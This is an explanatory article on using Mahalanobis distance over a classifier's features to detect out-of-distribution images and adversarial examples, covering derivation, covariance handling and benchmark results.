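# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial attacks with Mahalanobis distance on a classifier's features

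## Abnormal inputs and how detectors are scored

In machine learning, out-of-distribution detection and adversarial-example detection both aim to recognise inputs for which a classifier's label should not be trusted. A classifier is a program that assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes. A network trained to tell ten kinds of animal and vehicle apart will assign one of the ten to a photograph of a house number, or to television static. Such out-of-distribution inputs usually arrive by accident, whereas an attacker creates an adversarial example by slightly altering an ordinary image so that the classifier mislabels it. Researchers mostly built and tested separate detectors for the two cases until Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed one score for both. The score uses the Mahalanobis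 distance, a distance from a mean that accounts for how much the data vary in each direction, to measure how far the network's internal description of an input lies from the nearest class of training data.

### From pixels to probabilities

A deep neural network computes its label in stages called layers. An image enters as a list of pixel values, each layer turns the list it receives into a new one, and the list at a given layer makes up the input's features there. The penultimate features, written f(x), are the last list before the class scores; in the 34-layer network that Lee and colleagues used they number 512. The final layer holds a weight vector wᵢ and an offset bᵢ for each class i, and computes a class score sᵢ = wᵢ·f(x) + bᵢ. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

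pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The class with the largest probability becomes the label, and researchers commonly call that probability the network's confidence.

The name "confidence" is misleading, because softmax measures how far one class's score is ahead of the others, not whether the input resembles any of the classes. If three classes have scores of 5, 0 and 0, the confidence is 98.7%. Scores of 105, 100 and 100 give the same confidence, because a constant added to every score cancels out. The exponential also magnifies small leads. Doubling the first set of scores to 10, 0 and 0 raises the confidence to 99.99%.

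*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that last observation for networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Most image classifiers of the period used these units. Such a network is linear within each of a finite number of regions of input space. As almost any input is multiplied by a growing factor, it eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the gaps between class scores grow in proportion to the factor and the confidence tends to 100%, provided no two classes have identical weights in that region. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have an upper limit, but the effect carries over. When Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise and then forced the result back into the allowed pixel range, a network trained on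 small photographs gave more than 95% confidence to 99.9% of the resulting images.

A classifier can be highly confident even on unscaled random noise. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports an average confidence of 91% when a classifier of handwritten digits was given random noise. Modern networks are even more confident on familiar images. *ADS-C* (2026) reports a median top probability above 0.99999 for a classifier of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes.

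### Out-of-distribution inputs

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detectors, makes this precise by requiring that the training distribution have almost no probability in the region where the other distribution has most of its probability. Its example is a picture of a car given to a classifier of animals. None of the classifier's labels is correct, so the only useful response is to flag the picture.

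Distributions can also differ while the classes stay the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) separates semantic shift, where a new category appears (a bicycle, for a system that has no such class), from covariate shift, where familiar categories appear under changed conditions, such as at night. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution, since a good classifier should still label it a dog. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) objects that existing benchmarks either left such images out or treated them as outliers. Outliers in a benchmark often come from a different collection of images, with different sharpness and colouring. A detector that only reacts to those differences scores well on the benchmark but raises false alarms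 whenever the weather changes. From here on, OOD means a new class unless the text mentions changed conditions.

Outliers also vary in how hard they are to detect. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues divide outliers by what the images show. Near-OOD images are other photographs of single objects, such as bottles and apples, while far-OOD images are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery. ImageNet's thousand classes leave no obvious gap between near and far, so for ImageNet they label an outlier set near-OOD if existing detectors did badly on it and far-OOD if they did better.

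### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example starts from a real input that the classifier labels correctly. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). As the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes it, adding a faint pattern of computed noise to a photograph of a panda makes an ImageNet classifier label it a gibbon. The pattern changes each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and a human viewer cannot see it.

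*Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024), a survey of both kinds of abnormal input, defines an adversarial example in the usual way, as an input x′ = x + δ that the classifier labels differently from x, where the size of δ is at most ε. The limit ε is called the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on how size is measured. It limits the change to any single pixel value under the L∞ norm, and the straight-line distance between the two images under the L2 norm.

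Such a small change can have a large effect because it acts on every pixel at once. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a linear score, w·x. If each of n pixel values shifts by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the score moves by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. Although ε is tiny, n is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image and far higher for a normal photograph. Networks behave linearly enough over short distances for the attack to work, even though they are not linear overall. With ε set to 0.1 on preprocessed CIFAR-10 images, the attack made a network mislabel 87% of them, with an average probability of 96.6% on the wrong labels.

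An OOD input happens to lie far from the training data, and none of the available labels fits it. An attacker makes an adversarial example by changing a real input only slightly, so one of the labels still fits. A single distance score can catch both only if the altered panda image, which has hardly moved in pixels, has moved a long way in the network's features.

### Scoring a detector

A post-hoc detector, meaning one that an engineer adds to a finished network without retraining it, needs a confidence score and a threshold. It accepts inputs that score above the threshold and flags the rest. Suppose 100 normal and 100 abnormal test inputs fall into three bands of score:

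| Score | Normal inputs | Abnormal inputs |
|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 5 |
| Middle | 25 | 15 |
| Low | 5 | 80 |

With the threshold between the low and middle bands, the detector accepts 95 of the 100 normal inputs, so its true positive rate (TPR) is 95%. It flags 80 of the 100 abnormal inputs, for a true negative rate (TNR) of 80%, and wrongly accepts the other 20, for a false positive rate (FPR) of 20%. The last two figures are the TNR at 95% TPR and the FPR at 95% TPR, which always add up to 100%. Fixing the TPR makes detectors comparable because each then rejects 5% of normal inputs.

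A different threshold would give different rates. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a single threshold. It is the probability that a random normal input scores higher than a random abnormal one, with ties counting half. The table contains 100 × 100 = 10,000 such pairs. Each of the 70 normal inputs in the high band scores higher than 95 abnormal inputs and ties with 5, so the band contributes 70 × 97.5 = 6,825. The middle band contributes 25 × 87.5 = 2,187.5, and the low band, which has ties but no wins, contributes 5 × 40 = 200. The total is 9,212.5, so the AUROC is 92.1%. Random scores would give about 50%, and a perfect detector would give 100%.

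None of these measures depends on how common abnormal inputs are, so a detector can score well even when most of its alarms are false. If only 100 of 10,000 inputs are abnormal, the detector in the table flags 80 of them along with 495 normal ones, and about six in seven alarms are false.

Papers also differ in which class they call "positive". Lee and colleagues use the term for normal inputs, as do Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. Zhang and colleagues use it for outliers, so a TPR of 95% means catching 95 of the 100 abnormal inputs. To reach that rate in the example, the threshold has to rise to the gap between the middle and high bands. The detector then flags 30 normal inputs, so its FPR at 95% TPR is 30%, compared with 20% under the first convention. The AUROC is the same under both conventions, as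 Hendrycks and Gimpel point out. From here on, positive means normal, so a high TNR and a low FPR are good.

### Scores that came before

The simplest score for OOD inputs is the classifier's softmax confidence, meaning its maximum softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline, and it works better than the failures above suggest. Their digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, but real digits usually scored higher. Because detection depends only on this ranking, the AUROC for telling noise from digits was still 90%.

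Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, report that softmax confidence usually achieves 75% to 99% AUROC across image datasets and networks. For networks trained on five small image collections, a softmax-based score averaged 88.4%. A density model fitted to the final features, closely related to the Mahalanobis score, raised the average to 92.6%. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points to outliers whose features coincide with those of normal images. If they are right, changing the score while keeping the same features can recover only about 4.2 of the 11.6 points lost. This assumes that their density model was about as good as such a model can be.

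Softmax confidence does worse than chance at detecting adversarial attacks. Hein and colleagues measured an average confidence of 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images, 80.0% on house numbers and 100.0% on adversarial images. The AUROC was 85.0% for the house numbers but 3.4% for the adversarial images, because the attack gave nearly all of them higher confidence than the real test images.

ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues, keeps the softmax but makes two changes. First, it divides every class score by a temperature T before applying the softmax. When T is as high as 1,000, the probabilities become almost equal. The largest then depends almost entirely on how far the top class score is above the average score, so it no longer clusters near 100%. Second, ODIN moves every pixel of the input by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the softmax score. This tends to raise the score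 more for normal images than for outliers. For a CIFAR-10 network tested against crops from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 other object classes, the two changes cut the FPR at 95% TPR from 34.7% to 4.3%.

Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's temperature and step size for each outlier set using 1,000 images from that set. A working system rarely has such images. Zhang and colleagues tuned ODIN on outliers from classes that did not occur in the test. On CIFAR-10, it then reached an AUROC of 82.9% for near-OOD images and 88.0% for far-OOD images, below the plain softmax baseline's 88.0% and 90.7%. The network and the outlier sets also differed, so the tuning may not explain the whole reversal.

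Earlier detectors of adversarial examples used the classifier's features rather than its output. Kernel density scores an input by how densely training examples cluster around it, and local intrinsic dimensionality scores it by the pattern of distances to its nearest neighbours. Lee and colleagues aimed to outperform these two methods at detecting attacks and ODIN at detecting outliers.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

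To test a detector of adversarial examples, researchers have to manufacture some. Lee and colleagues used four standard attacks, and measured how each affected a network that labelled 93.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly:

| Attack | Method | Accuracy under attack | Average largest change to a pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (fast gradient sign method) | One step of equal size on every pixel, in the direction that increases the classifier's error | 24.0% | 0.25 |
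| BIM (basic iterative method) | Many smaller FGSM steps, kept within the budget | 0.02% | 0.26 |
| DeepFool | A search for the closest image with a different label | 0.33% | 0.36 |
| Carlini-Wagner | A slow optimisation that trades the size of the change against its effect on the label | 0.00% | 0.08 |

FGSM is the crudest of these attacks. Carlini and Wagner note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that its inventors designed it to be fast rather than to find the smallest change that works. Carlini and Wagner's own attack did more damage here while altering the images a third as much. DeepFool's large figure looks odd because the method seeks the closest misclassified image. The figure is probably large because it measures only the change to the most altered pixel, whereas DeepFool limits the change to the image as a whole.

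All four attacks in this experiment were fixed, meaning they were built to fool the classifier without taking the detector into account. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the detector works and looks for an image that both gets the wrong label and scores above the detector's threshold. Karunanayake and colleagues similarly distinguish attacks on the classifier from attacks on the detector, and they add the case of an attacker who alters an outlier until the detector accepts it. An attacker can adapt an existing method, such as BIM's iterative procedure, by following the gradient of the detector's score as well as that of the classifier's error. ODIN's adjustment of the input already shows that small changes to the pixels can raise such a score. A detection rate measured on fixed attacks therefore holds for attackers who are unaware of the detector or ignore it, but may not hold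 for adaptive ones.

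## How the Mahalanobis score is derived and computed

Softmax confidence fails on inputs far from the training data because it only compares the classes with one another. Lee and colleagues derived a score that also measures how well the input fits its best class. They started from a statistical model of the features under which softmax probabilities are exactly right.

### From Gaussian classes to a softmax

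The lecture notes for Stanford's machine-learning course CS229 distinguish two kinds of classifier. A discriminative classifier, such as a softmax network, models the probability of each class given the input. A generative classifier models how the inputs of each class are distributed and uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each class.

Gaussian discriminant analysis is a generative method in which every class follows a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to several dimensions. Let z = f(x) be a feature vector with d entries. The density of class i at z is then

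p(z | i) = (2π)^(−d/2) |S|^(−1/2) exp(−½ Dᵢ²(z)), where Dᵢ²(z) = (z − μᵢ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μᵢ)

Here μᵢ is the mean of class i and S is the covariance matrix, which most papers write as Σ. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual features, and the other entries measure how pairs of features vary together. S has no subscript because all classes share it, an assumption called tied covariance. Dᵢ²(z) is the squared Mahalanobis distance from z to μᵢ.

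If a fraction βᵢ of all inputs belong to class i, Bayes' rule gives

P(i | z) = βᵢ exp(−½ Dᵢ²(z)) / Σⱼ βⱼ exp(−½ Dⱼ²(z))

The factor in front of the exponential is the same for every class, so it has already cancelled. Multiplying out the distance gives three terms:

Dᵢ²(z) = zᵀS⁻¹z − 2μᵢᵀS⁻¹z + μᵢᵀS⁻¹μᵢ

The first term is quadratic in z and does not depend on the class. It contributes the same factor, exp(−½ zᵀS⁻¹z), to the numerator and to every term of the denominator, so it cancels too. This leaves

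P(i | z) = exp(wᵢ·z + bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·z + bⱼ), with wᵢ = S⁻¹μᵢ and bᵢ = −½ μᵢᵀS⁻¹μᵢ + log βᵢ

This is exactly the softmax of linear scores that a network's final layer computes. The result depends on the tied covariance. If each class had its own matrix Sᵢ, the quadratic terms would differ between classes and the scores would no longer be linear.

Softmax depends only on the ratios between the densities p(z | i), and these ratios can grow without limit even as every density falls towards zero. A detector that uses the densities themselves can identify inputs that fit no class.

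### Why the Gaussian model is a hypothesis

Gaussian features lead to a softmax, as shown above, but the softmax in a trained network doesn't imply that its features are Gaussian. The Stanford CS229 notes give a counterexample with two classes of counts that follow Poisson distributions with means λ₀ and λ₁. The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities at a count x is x·log(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀). This is linear in x, so the class probabilities have the softmax form even though the counts are not Gaussian.

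The problem extends beyond this example because a softmax specifies the probability of each class at every point z, but not how often inputs land at z. It is compatible with any overall distribution of features, so it can't provide the distribution that an outlier detector needs. Lee and colleagues therefore wrote only that the features "might" follow Gaussian distributions, and looked for support in experiments.

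They first estimated the model from the N training images, Nᵢ of which belong to class i:

μ̂ᵢ = (1/Nᵢ) × the sum of f(x) over the training images of class i

Ŝ = (1/N) × the sum of (f(x) − μ̂ᵢ)(f(x) − μ̂ᵢ)ᵀ over all training images, where i is the class of x

Then they discarded the network's final layer and assigned each test image to the class with the smallest Dᵢ². On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), this rule was about as accurate as the original softmax. They considered this notable because generative classifiers trained from scratch usually do much worse than discriminative ones. They also plotted the CIFAR-10 features in two dimensions, where the ten classes formed clearly separate clusters.

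Neither result is strong evidence for the Gaussian model. Clusters can be separate whatever their shape. The accuracy test checks only which class is nearest. That depends on differences between distances, and the quadratic term cancels in those differences, as in the derivation. With ten classes, the differences involve at most nine directions in feature space. The ResNet's penultimate layer has 512 dimensions, so the test could not reveal a poor fit in the other 503.

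Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection*, provide a comparison that bears this out. They fitted three models to the features of CIFAR-10 networks and classified test images with each. These are their accuracies for the outermost layer they tested:

| Model of the features | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
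| Gaussians with tied covariance | 89.9% | 89.8% |
| Gaussians with a separate covariance per class | 90.5% | 90.0% |
| Mixture of several Gaussians per class | 90.2% | 90.3% |
| The network's own softmax | 89.1% | 89.1% |

The three models make incompatible assumptions, but all match the softmax classifier's accuracy. Good accuracy therefore doesn't show that the classes share a covariance or that each class is a single Gaussian.

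In 2018, a conference reviewer of the paper by Lee and colleagues similarly complained that it neither analyzed whether the Gaussian assumption was reasonable nor justified giving every class the same covariance. After reading the reply to the reviews, the reviewer credited the method with state-of-the-art detection of outliers but still wanted more analysis and clearer justifications. A score based on a wrong model of the features can still rank inputs usefully, so its ability to detect abnormal inputs has to be tested separately.

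### The score

The confidence score is the negative of the squared distance to the nearest class:

M(x) = maxᵢ [ −(f(x) − μ̂ᵢ)ᵀ Ŝ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ̂ᵢ) ]

The score M(x) is never positive, and values closer to zero mean a more typical input. If the Gaussian model holds, M(x) equals twice the log-density of the best-fitting class plus a constant. The constant is the same for all inputs and classes, so ranking by distance is the same as ranking by density. This would no longer be true if each class had its own covariance because, as Ahuja and colleagues point out, the log-density would then also contain a term for the size of that covariance.

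The covariance matrix determines which deviations count most. Its eigenvectors u₁, …, u_d are perpendicular directions along which the features vary independently, in the sense of having no correlation, and its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d are the variances along them. In these terms the distance is a plain sum:

Dᵢ²(z) = (u₁·(z − μᵢ))² / λ₁ + … + (u_d·(z − μᵢ))² / λ_d

Each term in the sum is a squared deviation divided by the variance in that direction. A deviation of one unit adds 0.01 to the sum where the variance is 100, and 100 where the variance is 0.01. *ReMaD* (2026) notes that the Mahalanobis distance becomes the straight-line (Euclidean) distance after whitening, which rescales every direction to a variance of 1.

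The score therefore gives the most weight to low-variance directions, although these are often useless for classification. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, ranked the 512 directions of a CIFAR-10 network's final features by variance. A simple classifier that used only the top nine reached 94.1% accuracy, the same as with all 512. With only the other 503, accuracy was 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing. Yet a distance computed from those 503 directions, using one mean for all the classes, separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 93.9%, the same as the full score. They concluded that the score works mainly because it uses information that is of little use for classification. If so, the link to softmax that Lee and colleagues used to derive the score does not explain why it works well.

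### A worked example

Suppose two equally common classes in a two-dimensional feature space have means (0, 0) and (10, 0) and share a covariance matrix with variance 4 along the first axis, 0.25 along the second, and no correlation. The formulas above give w₁ = (0, 0), b₁ = 0, w₂ = (2.5, 0) and b₂ = −12.5. The second coordinate has a weight of zero in both classes, so it has no effect on the softmax.

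Consider the points A = (3, 0), B = (0, 1.5) and C = (−20, 0). All three are nearest to the first class. For A, the squared Mahalanobis distance to the first mean is 3²/4 = 2.25, and to the second it is 7²/4 = 12.25. The softmax probability of the first class is 1/(1 + exp(−½ × 10)), or about 0.993. The same calculation for the other points gives:

| Point | Euclidean distance to nearest mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Softmax confidence |
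|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2.25 | 0.993 |
| B | 1.5 | 9 | 0.999996 |
| C | 20 | 100 | 1 − 7 × 10⁻²⁸ |

If the features are Gaussian, the squared distance of a class member from its class mean follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features. This distribution can be used to choose a threshold. With two features, the share of members beyond a squared distance t is exp(−t/2), so 5% lie beyond 5.99. About a third of members lie farther out than A, 1.1% farther than B, and practically none farther than C. A detector with a threshold of 5.99 accepts A and flags B and C.

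Softmax confidence ranks the three points in the opposite order, with the highest confidence for C. C gets high confidence because it is far away, an effect Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks. B is only 1.5 units from the mean, half as far as A, so a detector based on Euclidean distance would rate B as more normal than A. But B deviates in a direction where members of the class hardly vary.

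Softmax confidence can also detect some outliers. The point (5, 0), halfway between the means, has a confidence of 50% and a squared Mahalanobis distance of 6.25, so both methods would flag it. The two scores disagree most about outliers that lie beyond the classes or off to one side.

In practice, researchers rarely use the chi-square formula to set the threshold, because real features may not be Gaussian. Lee and colleagues instead chose the threshold that gives a true positive rate of 95%.

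### The full detector

The complete method of Lee and colleagues adds two refinements, a small change to the input and a combination of scores from several layers. For each new input x, the detector carries out these steps at every layer ℓ that it uses:

1. It computes the features f_ℓ(x) and finds the nearest class i, using class means and a tied covariance estimated for that layer.
2. It moves every pixel by a fixed amount ε in the direction that reduces the distance to that class: x̂ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ Dᵢ²(f_ℓ(x))).
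3. It runs the altered input x̂ through the network and records the layer's score, M_ℓ, which is the negative squared distance to the class now nearest.

The final score is a weighted sum, α₁M₁ + α₂M₂ + … + α_L M_L.

ResNet and DenseNet, the two types of network in the tests, consist of several blocks of layers, and the detector uses the output of each block. That output is a stack of grids called channels, and each channel records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the image. Lee and colleagues average each channel over all positions, which leaves one number per channel and discards the pattern's location. A block with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid outputs 65,536 numbers, and their covariance matrix would have about 4.3 billion entries. Averaging leaves 64 numbers, whose covariance matrix has 4,096 entries.

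A reviewer noted that the paper left out the resulting feature sizes. *IGEOOD* (Gomes, Alberge and colleagues, 2022) later reported them for the same two types of network, including the first convolutional layer. The sizes are 24, 108, 150 and 342 for DenseNet, and 64, 64, 128, 256 and 512 for ResNet.

**The change to the input.** Step 2 resembles ODIN's pre-processing, but it raises the Mahalanobis score instead of the softmax score. It has the same form as the FGSM attack but the opposite purpose, since it is meant to make the input look more typical. *Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection* (Zisselman and Tamar, 2020) interprets it as increasing the input's likelihood under the Gaussian model. Lee and colleagues selected ε from eleven values between 0 and 0.2, and found that the change made normal inputs and outliers easier to separate.

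They did not explain why, which the reviewers also objected to. The geometry of the distance suggests the reverse. If the points in the worked example were themselves the inputs, a step of 0.1 would lower A's squared distance from 2.25 to 2.10, B's from 9 to 7.84 and C's from 100 to 99.0. The squared distance falls more for the two outliers than for the normal point because it changes faster the larger it is. Any benefit must therefore come from the network between pixels and features, whose features would have to respond more strongly to such changes for normal images.

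The method computes a score at each layer and combines them, because features from earlier blocks often gave better detection than the final ones. The theory offers little support for using the inner layers, since the softmax derivation concerns only the features that feed the final layer. Ahuja and colleagues note that even if the tied-covariance assumption were valid there, it would not carry over to the inner layers.

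The layers' scores are also on different scales. Over the training images, the squared distance to an image's own class mean averages exactly d, the number of features, whatever the features' distribution. This average is 64 for a layer with 64 features and 512 for a layer with 512, so an unweighted sum would give the larger layer more influence.

Lee and colleagues set the layer weights with logistic regression, which estimates the probability that an input is normal as 1/(1 + exp(−(α₀ + α₁M₁ + … + α_L M_L))), where each M is a layer's score and the α multiplying it is that layer's weight. The regression finds the weights that best separate labelled examples of normal and abnormal inputs, and a layer that does not help receives a weight near zero. To detect outliers, they fitted the weights on 1,000 normal images and 1,000 images from the outlier set itself. To detect attacks, they set aside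 10% of the test images and used normal, attacked and randomly perturbed versions of them.

The basic score M(x) requires only training data, but the full detector also requires examples of the inputs it is meant to detect. One reviewer objected that if the designer already knows what the outliers look like, the task is only an ordinary two-class problem. Lee and colleagues also tried a version that needs no outliers and instead uses FGSM images made from normal ones as the abnormal examples. *TrustMix* (2026) replaces the regression with a plain average of the distances at each block, so it cannot give unhelpful layers less weight.

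### Computing cost

To fit the detector, the software collects features in one pass over the training images, then computes the means and inverts one covariance matrix per layer. *TrustMix* describes the inversion as a one-time step that takes negligible computation compared with training. For a 512-feature layer, the inverse has 262,144 entries, which is tiny compared with the size of the network.

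The size of the covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of features, and the work of inverting it grows with roughly the cube. *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (2022), a study of lung scans, reports that estimating the covariance of about 10,000 features took at most a few minutes on a desktop processor, and that times rose abruptly beyond that number. The study had to reduce the number of features from its network to make the calculation feasible.

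The basic score adds little computation for each new input, because the classifier has already produced the features and only a few matrix multiplications remain. Changing the input takes much more computation. Each layer needs its own gradient, which requires a backward pass through the network, and then a forward pass for the altered image. With five layers, that makes up to five backward passes and six forward passes, while classification alone takes one forward pass.

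### When the covariance matrix has no inverse

If the features do not vary at all in some direction, the covariance matrix is singular and the formula fails because it divides by a variance of zero. This happens when a feature is always zero or when there are too few training images. The covariance of n images around their own mean can have non-zero variance in at most n − 1 independent directions.

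Tied covariance also has a practical justification, separate from the softmax argument. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so a separate covariance matrix for each class would have rank at most 499, too low to invert in the ResNet's 512-dimensional feature space. A tied matrix uses all 50,000 images. Ahuja and colleagues make this point even though they prefer separate covariances, and they reduce the number of features first to make those workable.

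Several remedies exist, and they treat directions with little or no variance very differently. Zisselman and Tamar, who attribute the approach to Lee and colleagues, use a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the non-zero variances and ignores directions with exactly zero variance. A direction with a tiny variance therefore gets an enormous weight, but an outlier that deviates only in zero-variance directions goes undetected. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) warns that the pseudo-inverse may hurt detection when training examples are few.

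A second remedy is to add a small constant to every diagonal entry of the covariance matrix before inverting it. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mahalanobis* adds 0.000001. Even a slight deviation in a zero-variance direction then produces a huge distance, whereas the pseudo-inverse ignores such deviations.

Shrinkage is a more careful version of the same idea. It replaces Ŝ with

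(1 − α) Ŝ + α (tr(Ŝ)/d) I

where I is the identity matrix, tr(Ŝ)/d is the average variance over all directions, and α is between 0 and 1. This raises the smallest variances and lowers the largest. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) chooses the amount with the Ledoit-Wolf formula, which minimises the expected squared error of the estimated matrix. Shrinkage also changes the ranking of deviations. In the worked example, α = 0.1 changes the variances from 4 and 0.25 to 3.81 and 0.44. B's squared distance falls from 9 to 5.1, while A's rises slightly from 2.25 to 2.4, so the gap between the outlier and the normal point narrows by more than half.

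The last option is to drop low-variance directions. *ReMaD* keeps only the highest-variance ones, on the grounds that many features are unused and that dividing by their small variances magnifies noise. Ahuja and colleagues kept enough directions to account for 99.5% of the variance, which removed up to 90% of the dimensions.

This advice conflicts with Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding that low-variance directions carry most of the signal, but both can be right for different networks. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) found in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* that some models needed only a few high-variance directions to detect outliers well, while others needed most of them.

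### Adding a new class

The same statistics allow a classifier to add a new class without retraining the network. Given labelled examples of the class, Lee and colleagues compute its mean μ̂ and covariance Ŝ_new from the existing features. With C existing classes, the tied covariance becomes C/(C + 1) × Ŝ + 1/(C + 1) × Ŝ_new, which gives every class equal weight however many examples it has. The classifier then assigns inputs to the nearest of the C + 1 means. In one test, they trained a network on half of the CIFAR-100 classes and added the other half one at a time. The area under the curve of accuracy on old classes against accuracy on new ones was 40.0% for this method, 32.9% for Euclidean distance and 32.7% for a softmax layer retrained with a few stored examples of the old classes.

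## The original tests on out-of-distribution images

Lee and colleagues tested the full detector on two kinds of network, a 100-layer DenseNet and a 34-layer ResNet, each trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They tested each of the six trained networks with three sets of outliers. Two of the sets, Tiny ImageNet and LSUN (photographs of ten kinds of scene), were the same for all six. The third was SVHN for the networks trained on CIFAR images, and CIFAR-10 for those trained on SVHN. This gave 18 tests, all on 32 × 32 pixel images.

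In the main version of the experiment, the Mahalanobis detector and ODIN were both tuned separately for each test, using images from that test's outlier set. The Mahalanobis detector beat both ODIN and softmax confidence in all 18 tests. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, it flagged 94.7% of outliers on average, compared with 72.0% for ODIN and 48.1% for softmax confidence. The gains were largest for classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. With the CIFAR-100 ResNet, for example, the Mahalanobis detector flagged 90.9% of LSUN images, compared with 45.6% for ODIN.

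### What each component contributed

For one of the 18 tests, the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the outliers, Lee and colleagues also measured the detector with and without its two refinements. The last column below lists what they chose with the help of SVHN images:

| Method | TNR at 95% TPR | AUROC | Chosen using SVHN images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32.5% | 89.9% | Nothing |
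| ODIN | 86.6% | 96.7% | Temperature and step size |
| Mahalanobis distance on the final features | 54.5% | 93.9% | Nothing |
| The same, with the change to the input | 92.3% | 98.3% | Step size |
| The same, with all layers combined | 91.5% | 98.4% | Layer weights |
| The same, with both | 96.4% | 99.1% | Step size and layer weights |

The distance alone detected outliers better than softmax confidence did, but its detection rate was 32 percentage points lower than ODIN's. Adding either refinement cut the share of missed outliers from 45.5% to 8% or 9%, and adding both cut it to 3.6%.

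The comparison with ODIN is uneven, however, because ODIN was tuned on SVHN images, while the plain distance had no settings to tune. Lee and colleagues also tuned ODIN and the full Mahalanobis detector on images attacked with FGSM instead of outliers. ODIN's rate then fell to 40.3%, below the plain distance's 54.5%, while the full detector reached 75.8%. So the distance carries useful information that softmax lacks, but about half of the 42 points that the two refinements added depended on tuning with SVHN images.

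The table doesn't show how much of the gain is due to the Mahalanobis distance itself. A reviewer of the paper by Lee and colleagues asked whether the gain came from the distance, the use of internal features, the combination of layers or the logistic regression. Combining Euclidean distances from the same layers with the same regression would have helped to answer this. Two comparisons in the paper partly substitute for that test. Euclidean distance on the final features was worse than Mahalanobis distance at separating Tiny ImageNet from CIFAR-10, and local intrinsic dimensionality, computed at the end of the same blocks, did worse in every outlier test. After reading the reply, the reviewer still wanted more controlled experiments.

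### Tuning on outliers and tuning on attacks

The version tuned on FGSM images is closer to real use, where examples of the outliers are rarely available. The table gives the TNR at 95% TPR for all 18 tests, first with tuning on the true outliers and then with tuning on FGSM images:

| Network and training data | SVHN as outliers (CIFAR-10 for networks trained on SVHN) | Tiny ImageNet as outliers | LSUN as outliers |
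|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 90.8% → 89.6% | 95.0% → 94.9% | 97.2% → 97.2% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 82.5% → 62.2% | 86.6% → 87.2% | 91.4% → 91.4% |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 96.8% → 97.5% | 99.9% → 99.9% | 100% → 100% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 96.4% → 75.8% | 97.1% → 95.5% | 98.9% → 98.1% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 91.9% → 41.9% | 90.9% → 70.3% | 90.9% → 56.6% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 98.4% → 94.1% | 99.9% → 99.2% | 99.9% → 99.9% |

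The rate changed by less than five points in 13 of the 18 tests. It fell by 20 to 50 points in the other five, three of which involved the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100.

Lee and colleagues concluded that the method is robust to the choice of settings and keeps its performance when tuned without outliers. The results only partly support this. When tuned on FGSM images, the detector beat softmax confidence and the FGSM-tuned ODIN in all 18 tests. They also stated that it beat an ODIN tuned on the true outliers. By TNR, it did so in 15 tests but not in the other three, which all used SVHN as the outliers. The largest shortfall was with the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, where ODIN flagged 62.7% of SVHN's house numbers and the Mahalanobis detector flagged 41.9%. The claim about performance is fair for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, but not for this ResNet, where the Mahalanobis detector missed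 one house number in twelve when tuned on true outliers and more than half when tuned on FGSM images.

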